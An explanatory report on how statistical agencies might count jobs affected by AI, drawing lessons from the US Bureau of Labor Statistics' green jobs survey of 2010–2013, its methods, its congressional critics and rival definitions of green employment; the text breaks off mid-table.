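# Counting jobs affected by AI: what statistical agencies can learn from green jobs

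## What official job statistics count

Official job statistics are the employment figures that government agencies collect and publish, such as the number of jobs in a country each month or the number of nurses in a state. In the United States, most of them come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department. As artificial intelligence has spread through workplaces, governments have come to want a count of the jobs it affects. The BLS has responded to a similar request before. It published totals of "green jobs" for 2010 and 2011, but its definition drew ridicule, and budget cuts ended the survey in 2013. A count of AI-affected jobs would rely on the same kinds of surveys and the same lists of occupations, so it would share their limits.

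### Jobs, workers, occupations, industries and tasks

Statisticians distinguish between a job and an occupation, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of work activities that one person performs, and an occupation as a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. For example, the job "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" belongs to the occupation of registered nurse.

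One worker can have two jobs, such as paralegal on weekdays and shop assistant on Saturdays. The government's monthly payroll survey counts that person twice, while its monthly household survey counts them once, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Employment Situation Report*.

An industry is a group of establishments, each a single place of business such as a factory, a shop or an office. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* assigns each establishment to an industry by its primary activity and counts everyone on the payroll in that industry, whatever their occupation. The number of jobs in an industry can therefore differ from the number in a related occupation. For example, the Bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* puts that occupation at 376,200 jobs in 2024, of which 74% were in legal services. The other 98,000 or so were in government,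 finance and elsewhere. The legal services industry also employs lawyers, receptionists and bookkeepers, who are included in the industry's total but not in the occupation's.

Tasks are the pieces of work that make up a job, such as filing a pleading with a court clerk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) notes that new technologies often replace some of a job's tasks and leave the rest, so people with the same job title in different decades may do quite different work.

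### Surveys and tax records

Agencies collect data on jobs by surveying households or employers, or by reusing administrative records, which employers file for other purposes such as tax. Most American job statistics come from four sources.

| Source | Who supplies the data | Unit | Occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | About 60,000 households, monthly | People | Yes, in less detail |
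| Current Employment Statistics | A sample of employers, monthly | Jobs | No, industry only |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | About 1.1 million establishments, over three years | Jobs | Yes |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Nearly all employers, through tax filings | Jobs | No, industry only |

Household surveys cover people employers cannot report on, especially the self-employed, and record age, sex, race and education. Their data on occupation are weaker because respondents describe their duties only very briefly, and in most household surveys the coder who assigns the occupation code cannot go back to ask what they meant. Employers know more about a job's duties, and coders can often contact them again.

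More detailed figures from employer sources take longer to produce. The monthly payroll survey asks how many people received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. It covers roughly a third of nonfarm payroll jobs, and the first estimates come out about three weeks later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) corrects them once a year against a near-complete count, about 97% of which comes from unemployment insurance tax records. Estimates by occupation take longer because the BLS pools six rounds of collection over three years to make each one.

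All the employer sources in the table also record changes in employment without the reasons for them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) points out. Suppose law firms across the country let paralegals go next spring. The payroll survey would soon show employment in legal services shrinking, but not which staff had left. The occupational survey would eventually show fewer paralegals, but with the drop spread across three years of data. Neither survey would show whether AI or something else caused the drop.

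### How a job gets its code

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the official US list of occupations. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, issues it, and every federal agency that publishes occupational statistics must use it. The current edition, from 2018, groups 867 detailed occupations into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code that shows where it fits in these groups. The code for paralegals and legal assistants, for example, is 23-2011, where 23 is the major group for legal occupations and the later digits identify the narrower categories.

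Coders classify a job mainly by the work performed, and sometimes also by the skills or training it needs. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* and the accompanying coding guidelines, they assign a job that fits two occupations to the one that requires more skill or, if the skill is equal, the one that takes up more of the worker's time. They put work that no detailed occupation describes in a residual "All Other" category. A file of job titles also matches each title to a single code.

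An occupational classification of this sort depends little on the tools people use or the cause their work serves. An accountant at a wind farm has the same code as other accountants, and a paralegal who drafts with an AI tool has the same code as one who drafts from an old template. The industry classification, which the United States shares with Canada and Mexico, works the same way, so a law firm that buys AI software is still classified as a law firm. Neither classification shows which jobs are "green" or "AI-affected", so an agency has to add those labels by asking a new question or making a judgment about whole categories.

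The official lists of industries and occupations also change slowly. The industry classification is reviewed every five years. The SOC has had five editions since 1977, and the 2018 revision took more than five years. After the next edition, due in 2028, the plan is to consider revisions every ten years. Revisions are slow partly because a committee of federal agencies must gather public proposals, publish recommendations and take comments again. The delay is also partly deliberate. A new occupation gets a code only if the BLS or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it, and the committee tries to keep each edition comparable with the one before, because any change to a category's boundaries risks breaking a data series.

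The drawback is that new kinds of work are not counted separately for years. Data scientists had no code of their own until 2018; before that, they were counted in the "All Other" category for mathematical occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* gives August 2024 as the close of the first comment period for the coming edition and 2027 as the date for the final structure. A kind of job that emerged after that first deadline can be raised only in the second round of comments. If it is missed then, it may have to wait until 2038.

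### What O*NET adds

The SOC describes each occupation in a few sentences. Researchers who need more detail use O*NET, a Labor Department database of each occupation's tasks, abilities and activities. It has data on 923 occupations and divides work slightly more finely than the SOC. In late 2024, the O*NET OnLine entry for paralegals and legal assistants listed 12 tasks. Several were paperwork and research, such as preparing legal documents and gathering statutes and decisions. Others involved working with people, such as meeting clients, calling witnesses to testify at a hearing and arbitrating disputes.

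Nearly every measure of AI exposure starts from O*NET, so changes to O*NET can affect the results. O*NET does not update all occupations at once. According to its *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release revised 218 occupations and recorded emerging tasks for 49, so one occupation's description may be years newer than another's. O*NET has also changed which tasks it lists. Its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that the relevance rating a task needs to stay on an occupation's list rose from 10% to 25%, which affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that were not then due for an update. Such a change can alter any measure based on the share of tasks AI can help with. If AI could help with six of 12 paralegal tasks, the share would be 50%. Removing two rarely performed tasks from the other six would raise it to 60%, even if neither AI nor paralegals' work had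 changed.

### One law firm, several counts

An "AI-affected job" can mean a job AI could help with, a job in which AI is used, or a job that has changed, disappeared or been created because of AI. These definitions can give different counts for the same employer. For example, a hypothetical law firm with ten paralegals buys an AI tool that drafts documents and searches case law. Six of them start using it. Some months later, one of the other four retires, and the partners leave the post empty.

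Exposure is how closely an occupation's tasks match what AI can do, or what records show people using it for. A person or an AI model rates the tasks, the ratings add up to a score, and if the score is above a cut-off, everyone in the occupation counts as exposed. All ten of the firm's paralegals were exposed the day before it bought anything. Nationally, the same procedure counts either all 376,200 paralegal jobs or none of them, depending on the cut-off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which published its own exposure ratings in August 2026, warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that exposure is neither a forecast of job losses nor an estimate of the probability that anyone will adopt AI. Even the ratings that draw on real conversations with AI products do not show whether workers in a given occupation used AI at work.

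Adoption means actual use, so the count is six if the paralegals answer the survey themselves. If the firm answers instead, it will report that it uses AI, and an analyst who then counts all its paralegals will again get ten.

The effect on employment is the hardest of the three counts to state, even for a firm this small. One post has gone, but whether AI removed it depends on whether the partners would have filled it without the tool. Business may simply have been slow. Saying that AI caused the loss is attribution, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The six users may now spend their mornings checking drafts instead of writing them, so under the "changed" part of the definition the count could be six, or seven with the empty post. The empty post also drops out of the other two counts, because exposure and adoption describe jobs that exist.

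Employment can also move in the opposite direction from what exposure suggests. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of cash machines, which American banks installed in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers grew because banks opened more branches and tellers moved on to explaining financial services. Teller numbers fell only later, as banking went online. An exposure-based count of tellers "affected by automation" would have been large from the start, while the effect on employment went from positive to negative over the decades. AI can also affect employment by preventing new jobs from being created. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the BLS expected paralegal employment to grow by only 600 and gave AI as one thing that may hold it back. If that is right, much of the effect will be jobs that employers never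 advertise, so there will be no laid-off workers to interview.

People who build AI, such as the engineers who wrote the firm's drafting tool, are a separate category. Counting them measures the size of a trade, as counting shipbuilders does. They are hard to count because the SOC does not identify AI builders as a group. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Revitalizing Federal Jobs Data* says the SOC has no categories for machine learning or AI roles, which is a little too strong, as many data scientists do machine learning and have had a code since 2018. Agencies also need a rule to separate this count from the other counts. An AI engineer's job exists because of AI, so a tally of jobs "created by AI" will include the builders unless someone decides to leave them out.

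### What a countable category needs

The SOC's principles largely explain why only some categories make good statistics. They provide three tests for any proposed count, and a fourth comes from the purpose of publishing totals.

Two coders who read the same job description should classify the job the same way. The SOC tries to ensure this with required duties, a tie-breaking rule and a file of job titles. Consistency is harder to achieve for AI because the term itself is hard to define. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a report the Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioned from the polling company Gallup, found no consensus among economists or computer scientists on what "artificial intelligence" means, and settled on the automation of cognitive tasks. Under that definition, one coder might count a paralegal's ordinary search software as AI, while another might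 count only a chatbot.

Respondents also have to be able to answer the question. An employer can look up how many people were on the payroll on the 12th, but it is much harder to know how many would have been there without AI. An earlier attempt to ask employers about causes had discouraging results. In the early 2000s the BLS asked employers why they had made mass layoffs, meaning layoffs that led to at least 50 unemployment insurance claims. The Congressional Research Service reports that from 2004 through 2011 employers attributed an average of 11,000 layoffs a year to work moving abroad. Later research on trade linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and the first leaves out small layoffs. But a manager whose factory cut staff because its customers now buy Chinese goods can also truthfully say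 that no work moved abroad. Similarly, a law firm that cut staff after losing clients to a rival with better software could truthfully say that it had not replaced anyone with software.

Official job counts also need to be comparable over time. If the total rises from one year to the next, the cause should be a change in the labor market, not in the method. This is difficult with AI because the technology changes every few months. Some of the ratings behind the BLS categories assume AI as it stood in mid-2023 at the latest, which keeps the measure consistent but based on obsolete models. Ratings redone each year would stay current, but they could rise steeply even if people's work hadn't changed.

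Finally, somebody must have a use for the total, because survey questions take up respondents' time. The Department of Labor (2024) asked the public for ways to reduce that burden when it gave notice of further O*NET data collection. A retraining program needs to know how many people have lost work and where they live. A college redesigning its paralegal course would rather know how many paralegals use AI, and for which tasks. The BLS offers its exposure categories as help with career planning, and a student choosing between two occupations needs to compare them, which a national total doesn't help with.

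## How the United States counted green jobs, and why it stopped

Demand for a count of green jobs was strong in the late 2000s. Congress passed a Green Jobs Act in 2007, and the economic stimulus law of 2009 put nearly $500 million into training people for green work. States, think tanks and consultants had begun to publish counts, each with its own definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asked for money to produce official figures and received it starting in fiscal year 2010, according to *BLS green jobs overview* (2013) by Sommers, an assistant commissioner at the Bureau. The work cost about $8 million a year, according to Furchtgott-Roth's *To Navigate $12M Sequester, BLS Cuts Green Jobs*.

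### A definition in two halves

The BLS wanted a definition that avoided policy judgments, fit the standard lists of industries and occupations, and was one employers could understand and apply using information they had. Its staff studied earlier work by Statistics Canada, Eurostat (the European Union's statistical office) and several U.S. states. They published a draft in March 2010, received 156 comments and issued the final version that September.

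The definition covers jobs in businesses whose goods or services "benefit the environment or conserve natural resources", and jobs in which workers make their own establishment's production greener, whatever it produces. A worker who assembles wind turbines for sale falls into the first category, and a bakery worker who runs the solar panels that power the ovens falls into the second. Some jobs fit both, so the BLS warned against adding the two counts together.

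For the first half, the BLS listed five groups of green goods and services:

1. Energy from renewable sources, such as wind, solar and hydropower.
2. Energy efficiency, including efficient appliances, vehicles and buildings.
3. Pollution reduction and removal, greenhouse gas reduction, and recycling and reuse. Nuclear power belongs here because of its low emissions.
4. Natural resources conservation, such as organic farming and sustainable forestry.
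5. Environmental compliance, education and training, and public awareness.

The BLS also had to decide how far along a supply chain a product stays green, and it counted only the stage at which the environment benefits. Growing organic lettuce counted, but hauling or selling it did not, because those steps do the environment no more good than hauling or selling ordinary lettuce. Steel made from scrap counted at the mill but not at the factory that turned it into shelving. Secondhand shops did count, because selling used goods is a form of reuse. To separate green products from similar ones, the BLS relied on existing labels such as Energy Star for appliances and the LEED standard for buildings. These labels are voluntary, so a builder who met the standard without seeking certification might not have reported the work as green.

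Staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) decided early on not to list green occupations, because the agency was interested in the product's effect on the environment, not the kind of work. (O*NET's developers did draw up such a list.) Some commenters wanted green jobs to be good jobs too, with decent pay, safe conditions or union membership. In *Measuring Green Jobs*, the BLS replied that it would then have to decide how much safety was enough, which is not a statistical agency's role.

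### From a firm's revenue to a number of jobs

BLS based the Green Goods and Services (GGS) survey on the first half of the definition. Its staff reviewed all of the nearly 1,200 detailed industries in the official classification and picked 333 that might produce something green, or 325 after the classification changed in 2012. These industries employed about a fifth of American wage and salary workers. The survey excluded all of health care, real estate, mining, and hotels and restaurants, and nearly all of retail. It missed any green product from an establishment in an unlisted industry.

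The BLS sampled about 120,000 establishments a year from the listed industries. Green production is uncommon, so under purely random sampling most questionnaires would have gone to establishments with nothing to report. The staff therefore compiled a list of about 13,000 establishments they already knew produced something green, and gave these a higher chance of selection.

Each establishment received one of 14 questionnaires, with examples suited to its industry. The construction form mentioned weatherization and LEED buildings, and only the agricultural form mentioned organic crops. The respondent first marked which of the listed green goods or services the establishment produced, then reported whether it had earned any revenue from them in the fiscal year and what percentage of total revenue they had brought in. Government offices, nonprofits and new businesses without sales instead gave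 the percentage of their employees who worked mainly on the green goods or services.

The BLS then multiplied that percentage by the establishment's total employment, which it already had from tax records. Fett, Haughton and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Green Industry Employment*, give the example of a plant with 100 employees that earns 65% of its revenue from scrubbers, which clean factory emissions, and the rest from ballpoint pens. The plant has 65 green jobs. For the national total, the BLS weighted each establishment by the number of similar ones it stood for:

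green jobs = sum of (weight × employment × green share)

An imaginary company makes only solar panels and has 40 employees, two of whom sweep the floors. Its green share of revenue is 100%, so the BLS counts all 40 jobs as green, including the sweepers', because it asks what the company sells and not what its employees do. If the company also starts selling ordinary roof tiles, and these bring in 30% of its revenue, the count falls to 28. In effect, each employee now counts as 0.7 of a green job, and the 28 jobs can't be matched to particular employees.

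Hall (2011), then the BLS commissioner, explained in *Statement of Keith Hall* that the rule is exact only if both kinds of product use similar inputs in similar proportions and doubling output takes double the inputs. If the panel line is heavily automated and needs only half of the company's staff, the true figure is 20 jobs, but the rule still gives 28. Price changes can also alter the count. Suppose the company earns $7 million from panels and $3 million from tiles, and then the price of panels halves. If it sells the same number of each, the green share of revenue drops from 70% to 54% and the count from 28 to about 22, though everyone is doing the same work as before.

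How much this mattered depends on how many green jobs were in mixed establishments. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, establishments that did only green work held 57% of green jobs in each year of the survey. The other 43% were in mixed establishments and were estimated by multiplying employment by a share.

The rule also made it hard to describe the jobs by occupation. The BLS could have applied each firm's green share to every occupation in it, but some solar installers would then have been counted as only partly green. Instead, it published occupations separately for establishments where all, some or none of the output was green. In November 2011, the all-green establishments had about 540,000 jobs in transportation and material moving, compared with 208,000 in production, according to Sommers.

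### What employers could answer

The BLS used revenue to estimate green jobs because employers could easily look up revenue by product. In early interviews and test mailings, they had trouble saying how many of their employees worked on a particular product, mostly because office and support staff work on all of them. Statistics Canada had found the same. The test respondents disagreed, however, on whether revenue was a fair stand-in for employment, and the final forms let employers report either one.

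After each round, the BLS called some respondents back to ask how it had gone. In the first follow-up, which aimed for about 1,000 interviews, 94% said the instructions were easy or very easy. But many had confused the two halves of the definition. For example, some businesses that recycled their own waste wanted to report this as a green service, even though they did not sell recycling services. Others could not see how the survey related to their industry, and companies with several sites were unsure which form belonged to which site. In the second follow-up, which reached roughly half of a sample of 6,300 green establishments, 85.5% rated their own estimate as good or very good. These ratings are only partly reassuring, because respondents who misunderstand a question can still be confident in their answers.

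Most of the sample was the same in both years, so the BLS could put the answers to a harder test by comparing an establishment's reports for 2010 and 2011. Fett and colleagues report that staff changed the status of 6,742 answers for 2010, either because the second round showed they were wrong or because the green share had moved by more than ten percentage points without explanation. About 84,000 establishments had responded for 2010, so this was roughly one answer in twelve.

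The results for power stations are also odd. The BLS counted both hydropower and nuclear power as green, so nearly all the jobs at these plants should have qualified. But in the first estimates, only 53% of jobs in private hydroelectric generation and 68% in nuclear generation were green. Some of these establishments may have had other lines of business, but some managers probably misread the form or did not think of their product as green.

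### The survey of green practices

For the second half of the definition, the BLS sent the Green Technologies and Practices survey to about 35,000 establishments in almost every industry. It asked whether each establishment used any of a list of technologies or practices, such as generating its own solar power or redesigning packaging to use less plastic. If so, it asked whether any employees spent time on them, and how many spent more than half their time. Employers then gave the job titles and wages of that last group.

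In August 2011, roughly three in four business establishments said they used one or more of the listed technologies or practices, but workers who spent more than half their time on them held only 854,700 jobs, or about 0.7% of employment. Much of the gap is due to the half-time rule. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopted it to exclude people who did no more than recycle office paper, but it also excluded engineers who spent two days a week cutting a factory's emissions.

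This survey attracted much less attention than the other, but it is the closer precedent for AI because most employers affected by AI will use it rather than sell it. The results suggest that the number of employers who use AI could differ greatly from the number of workers who spend most of their time working with it, even if both counts were accurate.

### From 3.1 million to 3.4 million

The BLS published its first total from the GGS survey on March 22, 2012. The United States had 3.1 million green goods and services jobs in 2010, or 2.4% of employment, and 2.3 million of those jobs were in the private sector. A year later, the BLS published a total of 3.4 million for 2011, or 2.6% of employment, and reported an increase of 157,746.

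The reported increase is smaller than the difference between 3.1 and 3.4 million because the BLS had revised the 2010 figure upward to 3,243,533 and measured the increase from there. Without the revision, the rise would have been around 270,000, and more than 110,000 of it would have come from changes in method.

One cause was the new industry classification. Under the old one, makers of vinyl and similar flooring had their own category, which was on the green list. The new classification merged them into a much larger category of miscellaneous plastics manufacturers, and that whole category went on the list. The estimate of green jobs in plastics products rose from 1,370 to 27,768. The BLS had postponed the 2011 release by some weeks to study the effects of the new classification.

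The other causes were statistical. When an establishment had answered in only one of the two years, staff now used that answer to help estimate the missing one. This affected 13,630 establishments for 2010. Federal offices were a particular gap in the first round, when their response rate was 36.4%, compared with 83.4% in the second. The BLS also changed how it adjusted the estimates to match known employment, as explained in its *Green Goods and Services Technical Note*.

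The effect on individual industries could be large. The figures below are all for 2010 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Green Goods and Services (GGS) private sector employment by detailed industry*.

| Industry (private sector) | Green jobs, first published | Green jobs, revised | Revised share of industry's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and employee buses | 160,896 | 167,924 | 91.9% |
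| Used merchandise stores | 106,865 | 110,651 | 88.2% |
| Engineering services | 100,847 | 113,031 | 13.0% |
| Iron and steel mills | 43,658 | 37,831 | 44.1% |
| Nuclear power generation | 35,755 | 39,818 | 75.7% |
| Turbines and turbine generators | 19,450 | 13,400 | 50.3% |
| Computers and peripherals | 2,033 | 23,706 | 14.9% |

The revision cut the number of jobs counted as green at turbine makers by nearly a third, even though turbine making is about as close as manufacturing gets to the popular image of a green industry. It also added more than 20,000 green jobs to the count for computer makers. Total employment in both industries did not change.

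The BLS put the standard error of the total at about 34,000, which gives a 90% margin of about 56,000 either way. That margin covers only sampling error, and the revision was twice as large. On the revised basis, the increase from 2010 to 2011 was 157,746, which is larger than its margin of about 59,000.

### Two hearings in Congress

Republicans in Congress began ridiculing the green jobs count before any total was available. On September 22, 2011, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, chaired by the California Republican Darrell Issa, held a hearing on the Obama administration's green energy policy. Fox News reported that Republicans pressed the labor secretary, Hilda Solis, on whether driving a hybrid bus was a green job, and she said it was. When Issa asked Hall about it, he learned that driving any bus counted, because mass transit was a green service. "Oh. My. Goodness,"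 Issa said. Hall later argued that each bus might replace dozens of cars.

The better-known exchange came on June 6, 2012, ten weeks after the total was published. The hearing was mostly about how the Labor Department gave reporters early access to statistics, but Issa also asked the acting BLS commissioner, John Galvin, about a list of jobs, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Addressing Concerns About the Integrity of the U.S. Department of Labor's Jobs* (2012). Issa asked whether someone who sweeps the floor at a solar panel factory had a green job. Galvin started to explain that a count of health care jobs would likewise cover everyone in the health care industry. Issa interrupted and asked again, and Galvin said yes. He also said yes to school bus drivers, garbage collectors, a teenager working in a used record shop, and an oil lobbyist who advocated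 on environmental issues.

Brookings' *The Absurd Politics of Green Jobs Counting*, a commentary from a Washington think tank that had made its own count, called both Issa and Galvin misinformed and pointed to the published list of industries. Issa insisted that employees at a bicycle shop counted, but secondhand stores were the only retailers included. Galvin agreed that the person who fuels a school bus has a green job. That would be true of a bus company employee, for the same reason as the floor sweeper, but not of a gas station attendant. Issa also spoke of more than 160,000 green jobs related to school bus drivers, but that figure covers everyone in the industry, including mechanics and office staff.

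Outside Congress, the fullest critique came from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Kreutzer (2012), in *BLS Green Jobs Report*, noted that the count included over 30 times as many green jobs in servicing septic tanks and portable toilets as in the solar power industry. The comparison is accurate but a little unfair, since the "solar power industry" here covers only companies that generate and sell electricity, not those that make or install panels. Kreutzer's point about steel is stronger. About half the jobs in steel mills counted as green because the mills melt down scrap, a practice that had been growing for decades without help from any green jobs program.

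Galvin defended the BLS by saying that it had used the same method as for any other industry, and had published the results in enough detail for anyone who disagreed with including an industry to take it out. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, brought out in questioning that the agency had similarly grouped existing jobs as "high-tech" before. Galvin also testified that Solis had not intervened in the definition. Brookings agreed with most of the BLS's decisions and considered the remaining differences minor. For instance, it would have left out people who repair Energy Star appliances, because repairing them is no greener than repairing other appliances.

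### Four separate failures

Much of this argument was at cross purposes, because the critics had found several faults and tended to treat them as one.

The jokes stemmed from a flaw in the BLS's definition of a green job, which depended on the merit of the product. The BLS had wanted to avoid policy judgments, but it had to make some to decide what benefits the environment. Hall's argument for buses is reasonable, but it is an argument about policy, as is the case for nuclear power. The BLS seems to have applied its definition consistently, as its defenders said, which answers the charge of cheating but not the objection that school bus drivers shouldn't be counted at all. Galvin's suggestion is workable in principle, and removing school buses and used merchandise stores would have lowered the first total from 3.1 million to about 2.9 million, but politicians and reporters rarely recalculate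 the totals they quote.

A count of AI-affected jobs can avoid this problem if raters judge tasks, because a floor sweeper at an AI company is no more exposed than one anywhere else. If an agency instead counts everyone who works for a company that makes or uses AI, it will count the sweeper too.

People also mistook existing jobs for new ones. The 3.1 million was the number of people in green jobs during 2010, and many of those jobs had existed before the phrase "green job" was used. At the June hearing, Issa accused the administration of "touting 3 million new jobs" and complained that the figure included work that had been around for generations. The BLS had never called the jobs new. But Brookings conceded that the administration had invited the criticism by taking credit for the 2.7 million green jobs in Brookings' own study, most of which existed before Obama took office.

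Even the increase from one year to the next included existing jobs that had become green. Construction supplied 101,932 of the 157,746 additional green jobs, while total private construction employment fell by 16,454. The BLS attributed the growth in green construction partly to more requirements that new buildings meet green standards, which means that many builders who already had jobs were now putting up certified buildings. News coverage left this out. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Green Job Growth Outpaced All Other Industries 2010-2011* (2013) relayed a report that green jobs were growing four times as fast as all other industries combined. A count of "AI jobs" could easily mislead in the same way, because it would rise whenever people like the law firm's paralegals took up a new tool, even if no one was hired.

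Supporters and opponents of green jobs policy also used the total to judge the policy, although it could not show the policy's effects. Cha, in *New BLS Report Shows 3.1 Million Green Jobs*, a blog post for the think tank Demos, welcomed "some very promising numbers". Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, cited the same total as good news that policymakers should welcome. Republicans measured the policy against a promise of five million new jobs in ten years, as in the committee's *How President Obama's Green Energy Agenda is Killing Jobs* (2011). Kreutzer called the total "useless for measuring the impact of green jobs policies". He was right on this narrow point, because the GGS survey collected nothing that could help determine what effect the subsidies had. But the BLS was partly to blame for this use of the total, because it had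 told the public that the data would be useful for "evaluating policy initiatives".

Budget cuts, rather than any of these three problems, ended the program. On March 1, 2013, President Obama ordered the automatic government-wide spending cuts known as sequestration, which an earlier budget law required. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had to save more than $30 million, or 5% of its budget, by the end of September. In *BLS 2013 Sequestration Information* (2013), the bureau announced that it would drop all its green jobs products, along with its statistics on mass layoffs and its international comparisons, to protect its core programs. A spokesman told Furchtgott-Roth that the agency preferred to eliminate whole products because spreading the cut evenly would put the quality of all its data at risk.

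Under that approach the green count was an obvious candidate because it was new, had its own budget and large survey, and was not needed for the monthly employment figures. The mockery may have made the choice easier, and Furchtgott-Roth, who had testified at the June hearing, called the decision "a triumph of common sense". But the BLS gave only budgetary reasons, and a better definition would not have made the survey cheaper. There is no direct evidence that the definition played a part.

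The 2011 results came out on March 19, about two weeks after the BLS announced the cuts. The BLS also dropped a second survey of green practices, which had been under way since the previous fall and was planned for publication that summer.

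## Other definitions of green jobs and their different totals

The BLS classified green jobs by what an establishment sold, so it counted the floor sweeper at a solar panel factory as having a green job. Other researchers have instead classified occupations, and then the tasks within them, mostly starting from O*NET's list of green occupations. This approach does not count the floor sweeper's job as green, but it has not produced an agreed total. One count based on the O*NET list is more than seven times the BLS figure of 2.6% of employment, while another is close to the BLS figure.

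### O*NET's list of green occupations

Dierdorff, Norton and colleagues (2009), in *Greening of the World of Work*, studied how green activities and technologies would affect the occupations in O*NET. The resulting scheme covers 12 sectors, including renewable energy, green construction and recycling. O*NET's *Green Occupations* divides the affected occupations into three categories:

- **Green Increased Demand:** existing occupations that will need more workers, but whose work does not change much. Bus drivers are an example, because cities that expand public transit have to hire more of them.
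- **Green Enhanced Skills:** existing occupations whose work changes significantly. Electrical engineers, for instance, now design systems to use as little power as possible.
- **Green New and Emerging:** new occupations that arise because green work has requirements of its own, such as wind turbine service technicians.

These examples come from *New Green Occupations for JobsEQ* (Cox, 2021), a blog post for the data company Chmura. Bus drivers, the subject of much mockery in Congress, are on this list too, but because of expected demand rather than what their employers sell.

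An occupational list treats all floor sweepers alike, whether they work at a solar panel factory or an oil refinery. But it also counts an electrician at a coal mine as green, because all electricians are in the increased-demand category.

*Characterising green employment* (Bowen, Kuralbayeva and Tipoe, 2018) counted everyone in the 204 listed occupations. Using BLS employment data for 2014, it put the total at 19.4% of American workers. The new and emerging occupations made up only 1.2%. Much of the rest came from large, ordinary occupations in the increased-demand category, such as carpenters, customer service representatives and first-line supervisors. By this count, 42.8% of workers in mining were in green occupations, although the BLS had left mining out of its survey of green goods and services.

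Bowen and colleagues describe the 19.4% as workers who "could currently" have green jobs, which is a weaker claim than saying they do have them. In that respect, their figure is more like a measure of AI exposure than a count of people doing green work.

### Counting tasks instead of whole occupations

O*NET's developers also wrote green tasks for the occupations whose work was changing or new. O*NET puts the number at 1,369 tasks across 138 occupations. The increased-demand occupations have no green tasks, since by definition their work stays the same. Researchers can therefore calculate how green each occupation is:

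green task share = number of green tasks / number of all tasks

Bowen and colleagues found that, on average, 30.4% of tasks were green in the enhanced-skills occupations and 59.4% in the new and emerging ones. The share was below 4% in one enhanced-skills occupation and 100% in others, but a count of whole occupations does not distinguish between them.

To get a national figure, researchers multiply each occupation's employment by its green task share and add up the results. Imagine a town with 1,000 workers, of whom 200 are in listed occupations:

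| Occupation | Workers | Green tasks | Green task share | Workers × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus drivers | 90 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Electrical engineers | 100 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 25 |
| Wind turbine technicians | 10 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 10 |
| Total | 200 | | | 35 |

Counting whole occupations puts 20% of the town's workers in green jobs, while using task shares gives 3.5%. The real figures differ about as much. *Measuring and characterising green jobs* (Apostel and Barslund, 2023), a literature review, reports that Vona and colleagues applied task shares to American employment from 2006 to 2014 and got about 3%.

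Like the BLS's fractions of a job, the 25 in the table can't be matched to particular engineers. Because the share is an average for the occupation, an engineer who designs efficient office lighting and one who wires oil platforms both count as 25% green. Data on occupations alone can't correct this.

Some researchers turn the share of green tasks back into a yes-or-no label by choosing a cut-off. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted an occupation as green if more than 10% of its tasks were green, and found that about 18% of its members' workers had green jobs. Østergaard and colleagues required every task to be green, and their estimates for four Nordic countries ranged from 3.5% to 5.3%. The International Monetary Fund used no cut-off and got 2–3% for a group of countries that included the United States and the European Union. These estimates cover different countries, so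 the cut-off does not explain the whole gap. Apostel and Barslund single out cut-offs as an example of choices that seem ad hoc.

### Why the estimates differ

Apostel and Barslund divide definitions of a green job into output definitions and process definitions, which match the two parts of the BLS definition. But a process definition can also cover any work that does little environmental harm, whether or not it makes production cleaner. Kapetaniou and McIvor took this approach and counted all jobs in industries with below-median carbon intensity as green, which came to 55% of UK jobs. Their method ignores pollution elsewhere in the supply chain, so an industry can look clean because its suppliers do the polluting.

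Either kind of definition can be applied to whole businesses and industries or to occupations. The review's estimates for the United States show how much these choices matter:

| What the estimate counts | Year | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who spend over half their time on green practices (BLS) | 2011 | 0.7% |
| Jobs making products on a narrow or a broad list | 2007 | 1.5% or 2.0% |
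| Jobs in proportion to green revenue (BLS) | 2011 | 2.6% |
| Jobs in proportion to green tasks | 2006–2014 | 3.0–3.1% |
| Occupations with green keywords in their task descriptions | 2010 | 6% |
| Jobs making any of about 3,800 green products and services | 2015–16 | 7.1% |
| Everyone in an occupation on O*NET's list | 2014 | 19.4% |

Apostel and Barslund attribute the spread in estimates partly to researchers counting different things, and they think the right estimate depends on its purpose. Counts based on businesses suit questions about how many jobs depend on green production, while counts based on occupations suit questions about retraining. Researchers also disagree on whether to include suppliers, such as mills that make steel for wind turbines. France's official observatory, Onemev, publishes separate figures for "green" jobs, whose purpose is environmental, and "greening" jobs,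 which have acquired an environmental component. In 2018, green jobs made up 0.5% of employment and greening jobs 14%. A combined total would not have shown that nearly all of these were greening jobs.

But some of the spread has nothing to do with purpose. O*NET's occupations are narrower than those in most employment data, so researchers need a crosswalk, a table that links the codes in one classification to the codes in another. Suppose a Portuguese occupation corresponds to four O*NET occupations, one of which is green. A researcher could count all of its workers as green, or a quarter of them, or a share that depends on how many people work in each of the four. Scholl and colleagues tried several such rules on Portuguese data for 2017, leaving out the increased-demand occupations:

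| Rule | Green share of Portuguese employment |
|---|---|
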